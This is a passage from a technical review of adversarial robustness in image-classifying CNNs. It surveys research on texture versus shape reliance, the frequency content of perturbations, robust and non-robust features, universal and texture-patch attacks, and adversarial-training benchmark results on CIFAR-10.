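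The bilateral filter, by contrast, removes too little. It left about half of the high-frequency energy, and it smooths faint fur much more than a zebra's stripes. The 79.5% accuracy was therefore measured on images that still had some texture, and removing all of it would probably have lowered accuracy further. People found the shuffled pictures much harder than the filtered ones, which also suggests that the two alterations were not equally strong.

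Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They described each picture by hand-designed measurements of detail at different sizes and orientations, without using a neural network. They then calculated J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, and defined a Semantic Degradation Index:

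SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

If an alteration reduces J from 2 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which removes fine detail, with grid distortion, which warps the picture. At equal index values, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. They concluded that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

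The choice of alteration probably explains more of this reversal than the matching does. At one blur setting, which Burgert and colleagues had also used, Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy, still far more than the 28% it kept in the shuffling experiment. The ranking changed largely because grid distortion, which leaves neighbouring parts joined, did less harm than shuffling. At a comparable setting, the ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy under grid distortion. Blur also weakens outlines. It reduced the correlation between the altered and original brightness gradients to 0.57, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape.

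Jiang and colleagues fitted the index, with up to 512 components, to the same 800 photographs they used for testing, so some of the separation it measures may be peculiar to those photographs. They make a good case against the earlier checks on shape by showing that moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape scores without making the object harder to recognise. They accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models and measurements they chose.

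### Local shape or texture in a small patch

The disagreement is partly about what "texture" and "shape" mean. A patch counts as texture only if it is large enough to contain several repetitions of a pattern. In a 37-pixel square, hairs two pixels wide repeat many times, but tabby stripes 15 pixels wide hardly repeat. The same pixels can be texture or shape depending on how much of the picture one considers. For example, a single honeycomb cell is a hexagon, and therefore a local shape, but a sheet of cells is a texture.

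*Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of the primary visual cortex, rates small image regions on a continuous scale from texture to shape. Regions with smooth edges running in a consistent direction score towards shape, those with fragmented, winding edges score towards texture, and those in the middle combine both. The scale does not settle the naming problem, because neat parallel stripes would score as shape even though they are a repeated surface pattern.

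Swapping two patches of fur leaves the fur recognisable, but cutting an ear in half and scattering the pieces destroys its shape. Shuffling the squares of an image can therefore distinguish fur from an ear if the squares are smaller than the ear and larger than the repeated element of the fur. No single grid size meets this condition for every object in a set of photographs.

*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) compared a standard CNN with a "shape-biased" version whose filters sample pixels three positions apart. Only the final layer was trained on each of several small datasets. The shape-biased version was more accurate on silhouettes and sketches, scoring 57.6% on sketches compared with 54.5% for the standard network, but less accurate on dog breeds, at 45.0% compared with 71.5%.

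Sawada and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker use of texture. But on a dataset of textures only, the two networks scored 46.8% and 46.6%. If wider spacing had damaged texture recognition in general, the shape-biased network should have done worse there too. Its errors on dogs may come from difficulty recognising small shapes such as ears and muzzles, or fine detail in both shape and texture.

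### A measure based on isolated cues

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (March 2026), Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in pictures from Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict experiment. The participants identified the shape 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. People's strong preference for shape may therefore be partly because they could not recognise some of the textures.

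Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, in which each picture contains only one cue. For shape, they drew an object's contours in white on black. For texture, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and reordered them. Burgert and colleagues used similar shuffling to remove local shape, so both groups treat what remains after shuffling as texture. The shapes come from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. Sixty-six people identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

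The score depends on the rank r of the correct label among all the network's classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ

Here N is the number of pictures. A correct label scores 1 if ranked first, 1/2 if ranked second and 1/100 if ranked hundredth. Unlike the older shape bias, this measure gives some credit when the correct label isn't ranked first, and it scores shape and texture separately. Kim and colleagues also calculate a texture preference by dividing texture sensitivity by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

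| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, one modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The standard ResNet-50 showed almost no texture preference, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.78 on the cue-conflict pictures. It also differed clearly from the BagNets, which recognised textures well but could do little with contours. Modern training improved the use of both cues, which fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that a network trained this way better tolerates the loss of either one.

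Adversarially trained networks have a much stronger shape bias than standard ones by the older measure. But on REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found no significant change in preference between texture and shape across 12 such networks, and in the example above, sensitivity to both fell slightly. If this is right, a network can become more robust to attacks without moving from texture to shape.

The near-even split for ResNet-50 depends on which categories the researchers chose. A different set of ten textures could have been easier or harder to recognise than the ten shapes. When they used less distinctive categories, most of the expected differences between training methods were no longer significant. They also judged the benchmark partly by whether it agreed with their expectations, one of which was that adversarial training would favour neither cue. REFINED-BIAS tests whether a model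 can recognise a cue on its own, so it doesn't measure which cue the model prefers when the two conflict, or how much it relies on either in a photograph.

### What remains of the first premise

The evidence supports a weaker form of the premise, that CNNs with standard ImageNet training rely mainly on local information, of which texture is an important part. The BagNets support this, as does the standard ResNet-50, which kept 83% of its accuracy when large squares of the image changed places. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim that CNNs recognise ordinary photographs mainly by repeated surface patterns. Burgert and colleagues' ranking counts against that claim and Jiang and colleagues' ranking supports it, but neither pair of alterations cleanly separates texture from local shape.

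Even the weaker premise holds more for some CNNs than for others, because training can considerably change the balance between texture and shape. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a CNN partly to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so emphasises edges. The new network's answers to cue-conflict pictures moved towards shape, and finer shuffling hurt it more than it hurt an ordinary network. Kihara and colleagues claim only that its preference shifted, since a network that prefers shape may still rely on texture.

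If CNNs rely on local information in general, a defence that only reduced their use of texture would still leave their detection of local parts, such as an ear or a wheel, open to attack.

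## Measurements of the perturbations, and attacks made from texture

The second premise of the texture argument is that gradient-based perturbations work by changing texture. This needs its own evidence, because an attack could fool a network that relies on texture by changing something else. Researchers have measured the perturbations, trained new networks on them, and tested attacks built from visible patterns.

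### Perturbations as sums of waves

Most measurements use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. For a grey image I that is N pixels wide and N pixels high,

F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

The sum runs over all pixels, and u and v are the numbers of cycles a wave completes across the width and height of the image. The magnitude of F(u, v) is the strength of that wave, and its square is the wave's energy. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark.

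Two perturbations within the same L-infinity bound can have most of their energy at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum. If an attacker brightens and darkens alternate columns of an image 224 pixels wide by 8 levels, all the perturbation's energy is at 112 cycles per image width, the highest frequency the image can hold. If the attacker instead brightens the left half by 8 levels and darkens the right half by 8, about 81% of the energy is at one cycle per image width.

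Some studies found that perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks produced high-frequency noise, and Ortega Caro and colleagues found more high-frequency energy in perturbations for networks with small shared filters. Others found that the frequencies depend on the images and the training. Yin and colleagues, who studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, concluded that attacks are not necessarily high-frequency, and that training on noisy images moved the perturbations towards lower frequencies. *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* shows perturbations for the same network designs trained on six texture datasets. Most look like dense, fine patterns, but those for photographs of outdoor ground also contain coloured spots and stripes.

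Part of the disagreement comes from image size. A wave eight pixels long spans a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, where it could be the size of a car's wheel. On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, it spans 1/28 of the width and is closer to surface detail.

The results also depend on whether researchers measure the perturbation's spectrum or compare the image's spectrum before and after the attack. Photographs have much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Noise with a strength of 10 at every frequency can change a wave of strength 1,000 by at most 1%, but it can double a wave of strength 10. The second method may therefore make an attack look high-frequency even when its noise is spread evenly across frequencies.

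A perturbation's frequencies also depend on what the attacker is allowed to change, not only on what the network responds to. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) replaced the usual limit on each pixel with separate limits on 64 frequency bands, based on how easily people notice changes in each band. This allowed larger changes at high frequencies. On four of six texture datasets, the attack fooled networks more often than existing attacks with a uniform pixel limit, and its perturbations were harder to see. Even if perturbations were consistently high-frequency, this would not show that the perturbations act on texture, since outlines can be high-frequency too.

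### Two attacks on ten networks

A 2022 study looked more directly for changes in texture by comparing the basic iterative method with an evolutionary attack, which uses only the network's outputs and improves an image by trial and error. The researchers chose ten pairs of ImageNet classes, each with an original and a target, and ten photographs for each pair. They attacked ten CNNs with each photograph and required the target class to reach a very high probability. Both attacks succeeded in 437 of the 1,000 cases, which gave 437 adversarial images per attack, made from 84 photographs.

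The gradient-based noise was mainly low-frequency, while the evolutionary noise had roughly equal strength at all frequencies. The researchers then removed one band of frequencies at a time from the finished images. Removing low frequencies weakened both attacks most. This filtering test is better evidence than the spectrum alone, because it tests which part of the noise affects the networks' classifications. However, the filter also removed low frequencies from the photograph itself, and the networks needed those to recognise the original object.

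Next, the researchers copied patches of each adversarial image into the unaltered photograph, one at a time. Almost every patch lowered the probability of the original class and raised that of the target, but no single patch made the target the most probable class. The full attack needed the small effects of many patches across the image.

They also cut the adversarial images into squares and shuffled them. In one of these tests, 41.8% of the gradient-based images still received the target label, whereas the evolutionary images behaved much like shuffled originals. Some of the gradient noise therefore worked even in the wrong place. As in other shuffling experiments, the cause could be texture or local shape.

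To measure texture, the researchers used a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, assuming that a higher probability for a class meant the image contained more of that class's texture. Perturbations made for an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered the BagNet's probability for the original class and raised its probability for the target by a smaller amount, which suggested that the attacks changed texture. But perturbations made for the BagNet had little effect on the ResNet-50, so the researchers concluded that changing texture was not sufficient and might be only a side effect of the attack.

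Maps of the changes showed that the original class's texture weakened in the same places where the noise most affected the attacked network. The original texture still dominated in those places, however, and the target's texture became dominant only in areas less related to the object. The changes in texture may therefore have helped to weaken the evidence for the original class without supplying much of the evidence for the target.

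Perturbations also lowered the probability of the original class more when the receiving network had a stronger texture bias. The researchers compared the BagNet, the ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, the last of which has the weakest texture bias. No image kept its target label when moved from one of these three networks to another. Across all ten CNNs, only 5.4% of the gradient-based images and none of the evolutionary ones kept their target label.

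The sample limits these conclusions, because the 84 photographs came from at most ten original classes and the researchers kept only cases in which both attacks succeeded with high confidence. Three networks are too few to establish a general relationship between texture bias and transfer, particularly as they also differ in receptive field and training images. Targeted attacks seldom transfer between any two CNNs, so the failure of the BagNet's perturbations on ResNet-50 is weak evidence against texture. A BagNet also responds to small shapes, so it does not measure texture alone. The comparison gives some reason to doubt the second premise but does not refute it.

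### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether perturbations contain information that helps to classify ordinary images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

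E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.5 for each of two features. If an attacker can lower the first by 0.3 on each image, its average is still 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower the second by 0.7, its average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it doesn't account for the attacker.

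To separate the two, Ilyas and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images generated afresh against its current weights. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where g is the list of responses in the network's second-to-last layer. They gave the result x′ the label of x. To the robust network, x′ resembled x. Any feature that this network did not use came from the random starting image, and so should have had no relation to the label. The researchers called the new collection the robust dataset. They made a non-robust dataset in the same way from an ordinarily trained network.

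They then trained new networks on each dataset by the ordinary method and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
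| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images gave an ordinarily trained network some robustness, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. This network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and found a larger gap under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The network trained on the robust dataset kept 2.0% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. When they used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset in the same way, the images resembled those of the non-robust dataset. They argue that ordinary training can learn non-robust features even from images built to contain robust ones, because a feature depends on both the image and how a network processes it.

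### Learning from mislabelled images

The second experiment tested the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network return that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class. For example, a picture that a person would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

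In one version they chose the targets at random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other, they gave all images of a class the same wrong target. If every dog in the training set were labelled "horse", for example, a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible form would classify every dog in the test set as a horse. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, with a budget of 3.

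| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on nine equally common classes. The networks had therefore learned something from the perturbations that also helped them classify real photographs. The result with fixed targets is particularly strong evidence of this, because a network relying on the visible objects would have consistently given wrong answers. Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones.

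This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn the same fragile but useful features, a perturbation that reverses those features for one network may also reverse them for another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples from the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

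### Replies and later tests

The journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments with responses. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, each reproduced the experiment on mislabelled images. Nobody reported a failed replication, and the disagreements were mostly about the explanation.

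In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed that a perturbation towards "cat" might contain faint traces of a cat's robust features, which a new network could amplify. With random targets, robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Goh found no evidence of leakage with fixed targets, so it does not explain the more surprising result obtained with them.

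*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network trained only on mislabelled, unaltered images can still learn to classify real images. The labels were another network's errors, which carry information about what that network had learned. The results of Ilyas and colleagues could partly reflect the same transfer of information between networks. That makes it harder to tell what the perturbations contain, but a new network still has to find some pattern in the images that predicts the labels.

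Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful. The method looks for a perturbation that fools one network but does not change the predictions of similarly trained networks. Crawford and colleagues trained networks on such images and got test accuracies of only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit errors peculiar to one network, which these researchers call bugs, rather than useful features.

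To find out how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a ResNet-50 from different random starting weights. They treated a perturbation as exploiting shared features if it changed the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would, and as close to a bug if it changed them by less than 10% of that amount. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful PGD examples fell below this threshold with a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did with the usual 8/255.

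The tests with random alterations support the same conclusion. At a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples kept the target label after flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, compared with 3.9% of the deliberately non-transferable ones. The test for bugs assumes that whatever the copies share is a real feature of the data, but networks with the same design and training images could also share errors. Still, at commonly used budgets, most gradient attacks appear to exploit something that networks learn in common.

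### Why a non-robust feature need not be a texture

Non-robust features are defined only by how well they predict the label and how far an attacker can change them, so they need not be textures, although both are supposed to be cues that networks use and people neglect. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a mathematical example in which each class is a Gaussian distribution and the images have no surface patterns.

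A version with two numbers per image shows how this works. In class 1, suppose the first number averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In class −1 the averages have the opposite signs. The best classifier weights each number by its average divided by its variance, so the score is x₁ + 250x₂. A typical member of class 1 scores 26. Lowering x₂ by 0.11 reduces the score to −1.5 and changes the answer to class −1. An attacker who changed only x₁ would have to lower it by more than 26.

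A classifier using only the second number, x₂, labels almost every image correctly, compared with about 84% for one using only the first. x₂ is fragile only because its values differ so little between classes on the attacker's scale. In boundary tilting, by contrast, the boundary leans towards a direction that may be almost useless for classification. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes the classifier treat every direction as noisier than it is, which reduces the weight on numbers like x₂.

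In real images, both texture and shape can be robust or fragile. A zebra's black and white stripes might differ by 150 brightness levels, so an attacker with a budget of 8 cannot remove them, and a suitable stripe detector could be robust. The same attacker could erase fur whose hairs differ by only four levels. A bird's outline may be much fainter against a dark hedge than against the sky. A network can also compute a fragile feature from a clearly visible pattern. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes features that are fragile only because they mix a robust signal with a useless, easily changed one.

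Reiichiro Nakano's comment in the Distill discussion suggests that robust features include texture. Nakano found that style transfer looked better with an adversarially trained network than with an ordinary one outside the VGG family. If adversarial training had removed texture from the network's responses, the results should have looked worse. The experiments on mislabelled images therefore show that perturbations contain useful information about classes, but not that this information is texture.

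### One pattern for many images

Some attacks do use patterns that people would call textures. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the network's answer on a large share of all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the first algorithm for finding one in 2017, using their earlier attack, DeepFool:

1. Start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Add v to a training image. If the network's label has not changed, use DeepFool to find a small further change that alters it.
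3. Add this change to v, then bring v back within the budget.
4. Go through the training images repeatedly until v changes enough of the labels.

Researchers measure success by the fooling rate, which is the share of n test images whose label changes:

FR = (1/n) Σ [ ŷ(xᵢ + v) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ) ]

Here ŷ is the network's label, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. Newer methods use PGD to raise the average loss over a batch of images, or train a second network to generate the pattern.

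*A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* reports universal perturbations, limited to 10 brightness levels, for networks trained to recognise textures instead of objects. The best fooling rate for each of the six datasets ranged from 81.5% for outdoor ground to 94.8% for everyday materials. Networks that have to rely on texture are thus easy to fool, but networks trained on handwritten digits are easy to fool too.

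Many universal perturbations look like dense textures. This may be because they must work on thousands of images, so they cannot depend on where the object is, and repeating a pattern across the whole image is an effective solution. A perturbation made for one photograph can depend on the object's position, so it need not work in the same way.

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, showed that a striped pattern can act as a universal perturbation even if nobody uses a gradient to design it. Its building block is a small patch of waves that fades towards the edges:

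g(x, y) = κ · exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos( 2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω) )

In this formula, κ sets the strength, σ controls how quickly the patch fades, λ is the frequency and ω is the direction. Adding many copies at random positions fills the image with stripes of similar width and direction. First-layer filters in CNNs often resemble such patches, so the researchers expected the networks to be sensitive to them.

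They drew 1,000 patterns at random and added each to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 12 brightness levels. For comparison, they used noise that randomly raised or lowered each value by the full 12 levels. The table gives the median share of labels changed.

| Network | Striped patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
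| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

The effect varied greatly between photographs. On VGG-19, a quarter of them changed label under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under at most 18.4%. Patterns that worked well on one network tended to work well on the others.

These results are good evidence that adding a faint surface pattern can disrupt a CNN, but sensitivity to stripes cannot by itself explain why gradient attacks succeed with much smaller changes. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack succeeded every time, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged about one brightness level, whereas the typical striped pattern used twelve levels and changed about a third of the labels. Some universal perturbations aimed at a network's early layers look like these stripes, so the two attacks may exploit some of the same filters.

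### Textures taken from other images

An attacker who does not need to keep the change small can borrow a texture from the target class. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, did this by adjusting a photograph to minimise

α · L(texture) + β · J(target class)

The first term measures the difference between the photograph's texture statistics and those of a picture from the target class. These statistics are a variant of Gram matrices, computed by multiplying responses from neighbouring layers of VGG-19. The second term is the classifier's loss for the target label. The researchers took the texture from the target-class picture whose internal features were closest to the photograph's, which made the result look more natural. They stopped after a few steps, before the photograph began to look like a painting.

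The attack produced the target label at least about 98% of the time on three CNNs. Examples made for ResNet-50 also fooled DenseNet-121 24.5% of the time and VGG-19 34.8%, compared with 17.3% and 13.0% for the basic iterative method. When people had three seconds to compare an altered picture with the original, they chose the altered one as more realistic 43.3% of the time; 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

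However, this attack does not rely on texture alone, because the second term uses the classifier's gradient. Its weight β is 0.001, compared with 250 for α, but the two losses are on different scales, so the weights do not show how much each contributes. Bhattad and colleagues also built an attack that changes only colours, and it succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on the same networks. If the success of the texture attack were enough to show that texture causes adversarial examples, this result would show that colour causes them too.

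*PatchAttack* gives a clearer comparison, because its attack never uses the target's gradient. The researchers built a dictionary of textures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they calculated Gram matrices from the most relevant parts of many training photographs, grouped the matrices into 30 clusters, and generated a texture from the centre of each cluster. A program then chose a texture, which piece of it to use and where to paste it. The program was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the reward depended on the target network's output. If one patch was not enough, the program added another.

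The researchers also tested rectangles of a single colour. These are the results for ResNet-50, on 1,000 photographs:

| Patches | Goal | Result | Average share of image covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Any wrong label | Accuracy fell from 72.8% to 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Best single colours | Any wrong label | Accuracy fell to 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Textured | Any wrong label | Accuracy fell to 0.3% | 3.1% |
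| Best single colours | Chosen label | 25.9% received it | 18.5% |
| Textured | Chosen label | 99.7% received it | 10.0% |

Plain patches could cause an error by hiding part of the object, so untargeted attacks did not need texture, but texture reduced the area needed and the average number of queries, which fell from more than 9,600 to 983. Targeted attacks depended on texture much more, apparently because the patches had to supply evidence for the new class. Some of that evidence may have been local shape, since textures generated from Gram matrices can contain recognisable pieces of objects.

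The researchers also tested a network with a strong shape bias, the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This network should have resisted if texture bias were the main weakness, but textured patches reduced its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.2%. In targeted attacks, the patches produced the chosen label for 96.3% to 100% of photographs, depending on patch size. They covered almost the same area as on an ordinary network. Its shape bias thus gave no visible protection even against an attack made from texture, where protection seemed most likely.

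Another network in the same study uses a defence called Feature Denoising, which combines adversarial training with layers that smooth the network's internal responses. It classified 61.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 45.5% after 100 steps of PGD. Plain coloured patches reduced its accuracy to 0.0% while covering an average of only 0.48% of the image. Its resistance to small changes across the whole image gave no protection against large changes in a small area. The success of visible textures therefore shows that texture can mislead CNNs, but it is little evidence of how an imperceptible perturbation misleads them.

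## Benchmark results for adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack a network while it learns and train it to classify the attacked images correctly. They can do this without knowing whether the attacks exploit textures or shapes. Most defences with high robust accuracy under AutoAttack use this method, so its results are the best available measure of how much training can reduce a network's vulnerability.

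### Minimising the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training considers the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget, and makes the average of that small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. Nobody can solve either part exactly for a deep network, so the training program alternates between rough solutions to the two. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used settings that are typical for CIFAR-10. One training step goes as follows:

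1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255.
3. Update the weights as in ordinary training, but with the perturbed images in place of the originals.
4. Discard the perturbations, because the next batch needs attacks on the new weights.

If a network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for a photograph of a cat, and PGD lowers this to 20%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61. Training then updates the weights using the higher loss. The ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

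Since the network trains only on perturbations that PGD finds, researchers test it afterwards with AutoAttack.

### The TRADES loss

An attacked network can be wrong for two reasons. It may misclassify the unaltered image, or it may classify that image correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's budget. A network with a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3% fails on 6.4% of images for the first reason and on 18.3% for the second. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a loss called TRADES with a term for each:

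J(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when p and q are the same and grows as they become more different. This term does not use the correct label and only penalises a prediction that changes under attack. β sets the weight of this penalty.

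Take two networks that must choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of a cat:

| | Probability of "cat", unaltered | Probability of "cat", attacked | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident network | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| Cautious network | 70% | 60% | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The confident network has the lower loss at β = 1, and the cautious one does at β = 5. Raising β should therefore increase robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy.

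Raising β, the weight on robustness in the training loss, may not improve robust accuracy in practice. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 with five values of β. Between β = 2 and β = 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and was highest at β = 3. Earlier work found that β = 5 was best for CNNs, so the best value depends on the network.

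### When single-step training collapses

Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by replacing the ten attack steps with a single FGSM step from a random starting point. Their ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 43.2% on the late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, just below the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

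Single-step training can also fail suddenly. Within about one pass through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

This happens because FGSM relies on the loss rising all the way along its step. A network can do well in training by bending the loss surface so that the loss peaks partway along the step and falls again by the end, which is an unintentional form of gradient masking. The network might then classify an image correctly after a change of 8 brightness levels but not after a change of 4. The training images nearly always lie towards the end of the step, so the weight updates never correct the peak. PGD finds the peak because it takes smaller steps.

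To detect the collapse, researchers run PGD on a small batch of images at intervals during training. If PGD accuracy drops sharply, they stop and return to the last good weights. FGSM accuracy does not fall, so it cannot serve as a warning. To prevent the collapse, they can add more random noise before the attack step, take a second step, or penalise differences between the network's gradients at neighbouring points, which keeps the loss surface closer to linear.

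*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses AutoAttack to compare several low-compute methods on CIFAR-10 at four perturbation budgets. "Free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, scored 40.2% and 28.0% at the two smaller budgets and 0.0% at the two larger ones. N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before its single step, scored 44.4%, 30.3%, 19.1% and 6.8% as the budget increased. Two-step PGD did about as well, except at the largest budget. Longer steps are riskier because a linear approximation becomes less accurate with distance.

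### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

Most of the leading CNNs on CIFAR-10 are WideResNets, residual networks with extra filters in every layer. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width. The table shows the main advances against perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
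| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Additional unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Network and data sizes chosen by scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

An undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.8% and 0.0%.

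The TRADES loss may contribute less to robust accuracy than the second row suggests. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so after a certain point robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) used ordinary PGD training, stopped early, and reached 53.4% robust accuracy on a wider network.

Larger networks helped mainly when there was more training data. Among one research group's entries on the 2020 RobustBench leaderboard, a WideResNet-34-20 trained without additional photographs scored 56.8%, and the larger WideResNet-70-16 scored only 57.1%. With additional photographs, the WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.9% and a smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.8%.

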